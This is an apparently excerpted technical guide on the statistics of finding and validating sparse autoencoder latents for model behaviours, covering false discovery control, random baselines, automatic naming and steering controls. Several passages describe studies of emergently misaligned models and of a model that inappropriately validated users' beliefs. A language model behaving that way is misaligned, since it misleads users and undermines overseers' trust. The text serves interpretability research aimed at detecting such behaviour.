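Claims about how a behaviour works need evidence from both signs of the activation difference. A search for rising latents can show that "these latents rise during emergent misalignment", but it can't establish that "emergent misalignment works by activating bad characters", because that claim also implies that nothing important was switched off. If the search finds nothing, the SAE may still have a feature for the behaviour, because the model may carry it out by turning something down.

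## How many features would look behavioural if there were nothing to find?

About half of all latents unrelated to the behaviour can pass a sign filter, so researchers usually also require a minimum difference. But an SAE has thousands of latents, and some will differ substantially between any two groups of texts by chance.

Suppose none of an SAE's 16,384 latents is related to the behaviour, and a researcher compares n texts that show it with n that don't. Each latent's Cohen's d is then approximately normally distributed around zero, with a standard error of √(2/n). With 25 texts per group, the standard error is 0.283, so a d of 0.5 is 1.77 standard errors above zero. By chance, about 3.85% of the latents, or roughly 630, would have a d above 0.5.

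| Texts per group | Latents with d above 0.5 | Latents with d above 0.8 | Typical largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 630 | 38 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 102 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3 | about 0 | 0.6 |

With 25 texts per group, 38 latents that track nothing would count as having a large effect. Ranking by absolute difference doubles the counts in the middle columns.

These counts grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary, but the largest d grows only slowly. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million latents. If all of them were active, then with 100 texts per group, about 6,900 would have a d above 0.5, and the largest d would be about 0.8.

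### Sparse and correlated latents

The normal approximation is slightly off even for well-behaved data. A t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives about 680 latents instead of 630. Sparsity can matter much more. Suppose a latent equals 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and there are 25 texts per group. If it is active on one or two texts, its d can't exceed 0.41, so it never passes the threshold of 0.5. If it is active on exactly three, its d reaches 0.51 and passes when all three show the behaviour. This happens by chance 11.7% of the time, three times as often as the approximation predicts.

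Correlation between latents doesn't change the average number that pass, but it makes the number vary more from one experiment to the next. Suppose the dictionary consists of about 164 clusters of 100 near-identical latents. With 100 texts per group, about three latents still pass on average, but no latents pass in 97% of experiments and a whole cluster of 100 passes in the other 3%. A researcher who expected three and found 100 would probably take this as overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

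The texts may be correlated too. Twenty-five prompts written from five templates may contain little more information than five independent prompts.

### Testing on the data used for selection

Picking latents with a high d and then reporting that same d as evidence is circular analysis, also known as double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for addressing this problem, traces warnings back to the 1940s and quotes Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

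The term became well known through neuroscience, where a brain scan measures activity at thousands of locations and researchers analyse the few that respond most. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%).

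In a simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B. The researchers chose the region's boundaries using the difference between A and D. The same data then showed a significant difference between A and B (p < 0.01), because the selection had favoured locations where noise raised the response to A. The distortion disappeared with independent data.

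Among the 630 latents that pass by chance with 25 texts per group, the average d is 0.61, but it is zero on new texts. A latent with a real but modest d of 0.3 passes about a quarter of the time, with an average measured d of 0.67 when it passes. In the selection data, it therefore looks almost the same as the false ones. On new texts its measured d averages 0.3, a drop of more than half even though the finding is correct.

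Collecting more texts reduces this inflation, and searching more widely increases it. *The random analyst* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme case. Let L be the number of candidate analyses, n the number of observations, θ the true value and σ the noise in one observation. If (ln L)/n approaches a constant c above zero as n grows, the selected estimate approaches θ + σ√(2c). More data then never removes the error, because L grows exponentially with n. Evaluating the selected analysis on independent data removes it, because the new estimate doesn't include the noise that influenced the selection.

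### Splitting, shuffling and limiting false discoveries

The simplest remedy is to split the texts:

1. Before selecting anything, divide the texts into a selection set and a confirmation set. Keep texts from the same template or source on the same side.
2. Rank the latents on the selection set. Write down which ones to test, with their predicted signs.
3. Score only those latents on the confirmation set.
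4. Report these new scores, with a correction for the number of latents tested.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a separate 1,755.

Splitting the texts leaves fewer for each step, but the confirmation step needs a much weaker correction. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts per group and accepts a 5% chance of any false discovery. Testing all 16,384 latents on all the texts requires a d of about 0.64. Using half the texts to choose 20 latents and the other half to test them requires about 0.56. But a real latent must first rank in the top 20, and the ranking is noisier with half the texts.

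Shuffling the labels shows how much the whole pipeline finds by chance:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts, keeping the group sizes the same. If the texts come in matched pairs, shuffle only within pairs.
2. Rerun every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer, the sign filter and any tuning.
3. Record how many latents pass and the highest score.
4. Repeat this, for example, 999 times. The p-value for the real highest score is one plus the number of shuffled runs that did at least as well, divided by 1,000.

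Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so the shuffled runs keep the sparsity and correlations of the real data, and the estimate doesn't rely on the normal approximation. If 900 latents pass with the real labels and an average of 650 pass with shuffled ones, chance could account for most of the list. Noël's shuffled-sign directions, described earlier, apply the same idea to a direction. Shuffling takes little compute if the pipeline only computes averages, because the language model doesn't have to run again. It is harder when a person chooses latents by reading examples, because that person would also have to read the shuffled results without knowing which were real.

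A researcher may be willing to accept some false discoveries in exchange for missing fewer real ones. The false discovery rate is the average share of selected latents that are false, over many repetitions of a study. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m latents and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a target rate q, such as 0.1.
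3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Keep the first k latents.

With 16,384 latents and 100 texts per group, a latent that passes alone needs a p-value below 0.000006, which corresponds to a d of about 0.62. If 50 latents pass together, the threshold is 0.0003, which corresponds to a d of about 0.48. The procedure is therefore more lenient when the data contain more signal.

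Its guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses a version that is valid under any dependence between latents and lets researchers stop collecting data at any point. Khera applies it to tests that switch a latent off and measure the effect.

Even when the average rate is 10%, more than 10% of a particular list can be false. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, offers a stronger guarantee for economists who use SAEs to compare texts. Carlson tests about 10,000 latents on as few as several hundred texts and limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. An additional step makes it very likely that the false share of the actual list stays below a chosen limit.

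### Knockoffs

In November 2025 Enkhbayar, in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied another method, called knockoffs, to SAE latents. It gives each latent an artificial competitor that cannot contain any extra information about the labels. Enkhbayar looked for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews:

1. From an SAE with 32,768 latents, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
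2. For each of these, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable that imitates the latent's correlations with the others. Don't use the sentiment labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. For each latent, calculate W, the absolute size of its weight minus the absolute size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1. Keep the latents with W ≥ t.

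A latent with no information about sentiment is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents scoring at least t below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many of those scoring at least t above theirs are false positives. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents (25%) met it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored that far below their knockoffs.

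Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active latents encode real information about sentiment and that the rest represent noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the classifier uses all the latents together. If two latents carry the same information, it may give weight to only one of them, and the other then fails the test even though it tracks sentiment. The 25% also applies only to the 512 most active latents, which might not include a latent for a rare behaviour.

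The guarantee also holds only if swapping a latent with its knockoff leaves the overall distribution of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero. Many SAE latents are zero on most texts, including one of the top three survivors, which was active on only 5.2% of sentences, so the swap would noticeably change the distribution. Running the same procedure on shuffled labels would show whether this matters in practice.

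### Models with nothing to find

All these methods test whether a latent is related to the labels, but not whether that relation depends on anything the language model learned. To test that, researchers can run the same pipeline on a model with random weights.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then tried to predict from the description which tokens activated it. For the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a control where every token received fresh random noise as input, the scores were close to chance.

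Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input. If so, an SAE may correctly describe the network's simple computation. A latent that responds to one word can have an accurate description even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

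The result also depends on the setting. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in small models, and they note that earlier studies clearly distinguished trained from random models in one-layer transformers and in models that process chess games.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying texts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

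The SAE that most closely matched the trained one on reconstruction and editing was only partly random. Its latents' directions started at random and could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. This limit still allows a lot of movement, since a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large have a similarity near zero. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, below the trained SAE's 0.72–0.74.

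The classification result is more worrying for feature discovery, because that test picks latents by comparing their mean activations in two groups. With one latent per concept, the SAE with fixed random directions and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The chance match comes from the latent's random direction rather than from the particular sample of texts. Like Noël's shuffled directions, a random latent can respond to a real difference between the groups, so its score can persist on new texts, and shuffling the labels won't reveal that the match arose by chance.

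Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this reading. Chanin audited the most widely used set of SAE tests and found two measures too unreliable to use. The others were noisier and less able to separate good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed. Similar scores for trained and random SAEs may therefore partly reflect poor tests.

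However, Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features were recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. A rare behaviour could therefore easily lack a latent of its own, and the top-ranked latent would then represent something else.

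### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain locations that appeared to respond. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has the same weakness. It also argues that claims about a model's internal workings are statistical, so they should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a plausible alternative, such as the same network with random weights.

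The paper's own example uses 300 film reviews and BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. Several summaries of the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, and the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

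The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because no information about the photographs reached the fish's brain, so every response was noise. A random network's activations depend on the words in its input, and "wonderful" and "dreadful" give different activations. A probe can therefore extract real information about sentiment from a random BERT, but this doesn't show that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. A random network is the right baseline for claims about what a model has learned, but it is too strict for a monitor, which only needs a signal that works.

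The paper focuses on a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. Corrections and random baselines don't solve this. A simple case is perfect aliasing, where two labels agree on every example.

### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a latent represents something definite in the language model, an SAE trained from another seed should usually contain it too. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents in SAEs for Llama-3-8B had a match in a second run, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

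Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that this pessimism is unwarranted. They reached a consistency of about 0.80 with an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active. But they measured the average similarity between paired latents, not the share that match. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only 50% pass the 0.7 threshold.

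Delisle and Tan reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) that the highest-ranked latents can be the least reproducible. They ranked latents by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. The top 50 were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in seven of ten models.

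The cause is a few extremely large activations, which language models produce on certain tokens. These can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, and an SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (12, 0, 0). One SAE might use two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 10. Their second entries cancel, so the weighted sum is (12, 0, 0). Another SAE might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but each latent in one has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 to either latent in the other.

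The example also shows why such latents rank so highly. Setting one of the first pair to zero leaves (6, −8, 0), which contains a large error in a direction unrelated to the original activation. The damage comes from breaking the cancellation, so it is weak evidence of what the latent represents.

Delisle and Tan tested three corrections:

- They removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.
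- For existing SAEs, they excluded latents with a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more to the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match.
- They penalised large latent activations during training. In the example above, the pair of latents has a total activation of 20, while a single latent along (1, 0, 0) needs only 12. In GPT-2 this penalty raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%.

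The finding concerns rankings by damage. A ranking by activation difference may not have the same fault, because large activations that occur equally in both groups of texts would mostly cancel in the subtraction. Two Gemma 2 models didn't show the problem. Researchers can check a candidate behavioural latent by looking for a match in an SAE trained from another seed and testing whether the match shows the same difference. A missing match doesn't prove that the latent is meaningless, because several latents in the second SAE may together do what it does in the first.

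### A real difference can have another cause

The apology latent from the first section's toy model would probably pass all these tests. With 100 texts per group, its d of about 2.7 is 19 standard errors above zero. The difference would persist in a confirmation set from the same source, disappear when the labels were shuffled, and remain significant after any correction for 16,384 tests. A common word like "sorry" would probably also have a latent in SAEs trained from other seeds. The tests show that the latent differs between the groups, but not that the behaviour causes the difference.

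Carlson's method can support causal claims when the texts come from a randomised experiment. If a coin toss decides which people receive some information, a later difference in what they write must be due to the information or to chance. Researchers usually can't assign refusal or deception randomly. They can randomise an instruction, but a difference then shows only the effect of the instruction.

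Discovery scores also don't measure whether a latent has a causal effect on what the model does. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an activation whose two entries are always equal. If the model's output depends only on the second entry, the first still predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first entry has no effect.

One study tested latents selected using false discovery control in four language models, on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. It compared how strongly each latent's activation predicted the output with how much a small change along the latent's direction would alter the output. The change typically had only 3–5% of the effect that the prediction implied. Among latents whose removal had any effect, the prediction gave the right direction of change in only 17–35% of cases. That range exaggerates the problem, because the predictions used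 only the last token, where many of these latents were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. A calculation from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation, gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases.

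## Do a feature's automatic name and its steering effect show what it represents?

After selecting a latent, researchers usually name it and steer with it. A latent that responds only to a cue can still get a name such as "refusal" and produce a matching change in the model's output. The name and the change therefore don't prove that the latent represents the behaviour, even though they can look like two independent confirmations.

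### How a language model names a latent

An SAE may have millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the names:

1. Researchers run the model under study on a large collection of text and record where each latent is active.
2. They show a second language model the passages that activate the latent most strongly and ask what these have in common.
3. They test the answer by having a language model use it to predict the latent's activity on other texts.

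One common score is the share of texts for which "active" or "inactive" is predicted correctly. Another is the correlation between predicted and real activations, token by token. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, calculated this correlation for names published on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. It averaged only 0.43 across 1,550 latents in Llama-3.1-8B.

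Naming a latent from its strongest examples ignores its weaker activations. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 on refusals to give medical advice and 2 on any other mention of a doctor. Its strongest examples are all refusals, so a language model would probably name it "refusing medical advice". But in a collection with 10 refusals and 500 other mentions of doctors, the refusals contribute 100 to the latent's total activation and the other mentions contribute 1,000. A difference in mean activation between two groups of texts would therefore mostly reflect how often each group mentions doctors.

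The strongest examples also don't include texts on which a latent should be active but isn't. For example, a latent might be active on 30% of refusals and on nothing else. If the test in step 3 uses ten texts that activate it and ten random texts without refusals, the name "refusal" predicts all 20 correctly, even though the latent is inactive on 70% of refusals.

### How often a latent misses similar texts

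Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this second problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten strongest, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar passages. The sensitivity score is the share of these new passages that activate the latent. They didn't show GPT-4.1-mini the latent's automatic name, because in early trials including names made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. They think some names were too general.

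Of 10,000 latents sampled from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 were suitable for the test. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning their automatic descriptions predicted their activity well. Even so, 82 of the 1,347 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less.

Poor writing doesn't explain why some generated passages failed to activate a latent. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of these passages as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

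With only ten passages per latent, some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. But the test excluded latents that were rarely active or that needed more context than a passage of about 20 tokens. A latent for deception could easily have both properties, so the 6% may be too low for behavioural latents.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If an SAE has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours leaving the mathematics latent inactive on algebra. A general refusal latent could likewise be inactive on medical refusals because the SAE has a more specific latent for them.

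### When the name is wrong

Automatic names can also be wrong about the examples themselves. Li and colleagues trained a language model to describe latents from their directions, using Neuronpedia's automatic names as the correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the trained model's descriptions of new latents against the published names. The researchers examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible score and attributed 43.5% of these apparent errors to ambiguous or incorrect published names. About 27% were real errors by the trained model, 18% involved latents active too rarely to describe reliably, and 11% were scoring mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini.

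One latent in the sample responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its published name refers to technical terms about computational processes, but the trained model correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

This doesn't mean that 43.5% of automatic names are bad. The sample contained only cases in which the description and the name completely disagreed, and bad names should be much more common there than among latents in general. But the sample would miss some bad names, because the trained model learned from names of the same kind and may have repeated their systematic mistakes. The judge would have counted those repeated mistakes as successes.

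### What activates a latent and what it changes

Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a latent may not predict what steering with it does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents in Gemma 2 models separately on their inputs and their effect on outputs. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output weights, to list the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly. A latent has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most are on this list. It has a high output score if amplifying it makes a token on the list much more likely after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

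Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores tended to occur in early layers and high output scores in late ones. For example, a latent in layer 8 was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but when they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "hair hair hair".

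Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. But the output score measures whether a latent makes particular words more likely, so a high score is not evidence that the latent represents anything broader than those words.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs across three models. They ranked them twice, by how well automatic descriptions predicted their latents' activity and by how well the latents worked for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was better for steering about 65% of the time. When they used only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, the correlation fell to about zero. These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how often an individual latent's name matches its effect.

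### Changing behaviour with a single word

A latent that only makes the word "sorry" more likely may still appear to represent refusal. Steering with it makes replies begin with "I'm sorry", and text that begins this way usually continues as a refusal. The resulting refusals may be real, so even a perfect grader would find that steering increased them. One way to detect this is to block the promoted words while the model writes and see whether refusals still increase.

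Language-model judges may also score a text higher simply because it names the target emotion. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards 27 emotions and had five language models judge the texts. The judges agreed more often about Llama's texts, which tended to name the emotion, than about Gemma's, which tended to convey it through scenes and imagery.

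The words a latent promoted didn't reliably indicate its steering effect. One Llama latent promoted "comedy" and related words so consistently that a language model gave its vocabulary the top rating, but the panel classified the steered text as embarrassment in two of three runs. Another latent, which promoted words such as "atmospheric" and "feeling", received a lower rating but produced awe in all three runs.

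Presa and de Oliveira also steered with two random latents as controls. One of them made Llama's output incoherent, and the panel classified that output as "confusion" in six of seven runs. The judges had to choose one of 12 emotions and couldn't answer that the text was broken. Presa and de Oliveira accepted a latent if the panel chose the target emotion in at least four of seven runs and no other emotion in more than one, so this random latent would have qualified as a confusion latent.

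Judges could make similar mistakes about other behaviours, for example by taking a failure to answer for a refusal or contradictory rambling for deception.

### Selecting latents by attribution

A pipeline can also use a latent's effect on the output to select candidates. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this with attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular completion (the text a model writes after a prompt).

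Let a_t be the activation at token t, d_i the direction of latent i, and ā the average activation over many prompts. For simplicity, the method uses the projection a_t · d_i instead of the latent's own activation. Ideally, researchers would replace this projection with its average and measure the change in the loss L:

ΔL = L(a_t · d_i ← ā · d_i) − L(a_t · d_i)

The loss is lower when the model gives the completion a higher probability, so if replacing the projection raises the loss, the latent was making the completion more likely.

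Calculating this exactly requires a separate run of the model for each latent, and OpenAI typically uses an SAE with two million. A first-order approximation avoids this by treating the loss as a straight line. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the slope along the latent's direction is g_t · d_i. The replacement changes the projection by (ā − a_t) · d_i. Multiplying the slope by this change gives the attribution:

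δ = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i)

If the slope is −0.2, the projection is 3 and its average is 1, then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the projection equals its average, δ is 0 regardless of the slope. A latent therefore scores highly only if it makes the completion more likely and is more active than usual.

The approximation can fail when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose a completion's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the projection. Replacing x = 6 with an average of 0 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69. The approximation gives an increase of only 0.015 because the curve is almost flat at x = 6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this limitation and point to methods that combine the slopes at several values.

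To focus on one behaviour, the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly on the same prompt until they had one completion with the behaviour and one without. They subtracted the attribution for the completion without the behaviour from the attribution for the one with it, then averaged the differences over the prompt's tokens and over all pairs. One study used 35 pairs from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

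The pairing gives some protection against confounds. The activations at the prompt's tokens are the same for both completions, so the difference at each token is

−((g_t − g′_t) · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i)

where g′_t is the gradient for the completion without the behaviour. A difference in topic or layout between prompts can't produce a high score, because both completions have the same prompt. The completions may still differ in style, however, and this affects the gradients. If the misaligned completions are angrier, a latent that makes angry words more likely can score highly.

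Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents by attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. They steered the misaligned model away from the behaviour and the aligned model towards it. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They expected this, because a latent can be more active in the misaligned model without affecting its answers.

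The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution, because one list came from paired completions by a single model and the other from two different models. Computing activation differences on the paired completions as well would show how much of the improvement came from the pairing.

### One latent for two behaviours

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other latent tested, misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as political argument and emotionally charged commentary, but the text that steering with it produced as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

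From the first study alone, a researcher might reasonably have called it a misalignment latent. The second study makes it more likely that the latent represents a general exaggerated style, which could make hostile answers more hostile and approving answers too approving. Steering with the latent on neutral requests, such as recipes, would help show how general the style is.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

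The multiple-choice study mentioned earlier, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), tested whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also cause them. It used eight datasets and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The experimenters presented each question in three templates and up to four answer orders. They measured how much each latent depended on the letter of the correct answer, the template, the answer order, and the topic or wording, and excluded any latent that ranked above the 80th percentile on any of these measures. Because this cutoff only compares latents with each other, a latent can pass it and still depend on format.

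For comparison, the study adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for finding latents related to hallucination. Of the 711 latents this method used, 95.5% failed the format and content filter in every setting where it had selected them.

The experimenters tested 55 latents that passed their filters, along with randomly chosen latents that were active on the same data. They set each latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. Then they measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

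| Where they intervened | Latents | Average size of the change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Question or answer options | Selected | 0.187 |
| Question or answer options | Random | 0.146 |
| Final token of the prompt | Selected | 0.154 |
| Final token of the prompt | Random | 0.237 |
| Final token of the prompt | HalluSAE | 1.760 |

At the final token, random latents had a larger effect than the selected ones. Without the random latents for comparison, a change of 0.154 might have looked like evidence that the selected latents were involved in the mistakes. The HalluSAE latents had by far the largest effect but were not detectably better at correcting answers. They were also active far more often (typically on 58% of prompts, against about 0.1% for the others), so this comparison isn't matched for activity.

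On the question and answer options, the selected latents corrected 0.189% of wrong answers and the random ones 0.058%. The study treats this difference as evidence of causal influence, but it counts every intervention separately, including up to five on the same latent and question. When each combination of latent and question is counted once, the selected latents have hardly any advantage, correcting an answer in 14 of 8,256 combinations (0.17%) compared with 8 of 5,709 (0.14%) for the random ones.

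When the template or answer order changed, the selected latents' effects were no more consistent in direction than those of random latents. Stronger steering produced a steadily larger effect in only 52% of combinations. The study concludes that these latents influence the competition between answers in a particular context and do not represent a general mechanism for mistakes.

### Steering grids

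Testing a latent at a single steering strength can miss much of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing a range of positive and negative strengths, and repeating the test with several latents at once and with random directions. The results form a grid, with a row for each condition and a column for each strength.

One test used a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The table shows how often the model's replies to questions about itself contained a disclaimer.

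| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction reduced disclaimers, but adding the latent should not have done so if the name described its effect. At +500 the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. However, only 12 of 96 replies avoided repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so part of the effect may be a breakdown in the model's writing.

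A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. When the experimenters subtracted it at a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of replies, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary remained almost as varied. The fall in disclaimers fits the latent's name, but nothing in the name suggests the change to "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that random directions do less damage than latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting one latent ruined 12.5% of replies to everyday requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting three latents together, with a combined push of about the same size, ruined 20.8%, and random directions of that size ruined none. In Qwen, subtracting sets of three latents unrelated to the original ones ruined between 8% and 54% of replies. Many latents may therefore seem to have a distinctive effect when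 compared with random directions, so random latents are the better control.

It is unclear how often a latent's name fails to match its effect. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no further clear case, but steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also degraded its writing. All three models are small, and nobody has checked the automatic measures of coherence against human ratings.

### Controls for a steering experiment

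Each control addresses a different alternative explanation for a change in behaviour.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any latent would have this effect | Steer with random latents that are active about as often and as strongly, using pushes of the same size |
| The effect appears only at one strength | Test several strengths in both directions |
| The latent changes the model's general style | Measure unrelated behaviours and ordinary tasks |
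| The text is broken | Check coherence, and let graders answer "incoherent" |
| The grader expects a certain result | Mix steered, unsteered and control outputs, and hide which is which |

The number of random latents matters, because a candidate that is no different from them still has a one in three chance of beating two random latents. That chance falls to 5% with 19 random latents and 1% with 99.

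To make each push the same size, Presa and de Oliveira divided each latent's direction by its length. The lengths in the Llama SAE they used ranged from 0.87 to 2.14, so without this step, multiplying every direction by the same number would have made some pushes about two and a half times as large as others.

Common coherence checks are too lenient. A detector for word loops and very short replies flagged none of the Qwen replies at +500, although most were highly repetitive. Another common check measures how probable the steered text is according to the unsteered model, but repeated phrases are easy to predict, so it can favour repetitive text over a real change of style. Measuring vocabulary variety and reading a sample of the outputs both catch more of these failures.

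### What a steering result establishes

A well-controlled steering experiment shows that adding a latent's direction at a given layer and strength changes the model's behaviour on prompts like those tested, and changes it more than comparable latents would. This can be enough for a developer who wants to control the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the latent is active when the behaviour occurs naturally, or that the model normally uses it.

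Let γ be the effect on the behaviour of steering with a latent. It is separate from α, the latent's response to the behaviour in f = αB + βC. A latent with α = 0.8, β = 0 and γ = 0 would be useful in a monitor, but steering with it would not affect the behaviour. If α were 0 and γ large, the latent would be useful for steering but not in a monitor.

To test whether the model normally uses a latent, researchers can take prompts where the behaviour occurs without steering and set the latent to its average value. If the behaviour becomes less common and other tasks are unaffected, the latent probably contributes to it. Attribution estimates the result of this test, which is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the model's own completions. If nothing changes, other latents may have compensated. Qwen, for example, could still write a recipe after researchers subtracted any one of three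 latents at moderate strength, but not reliably after they subtracted all three.

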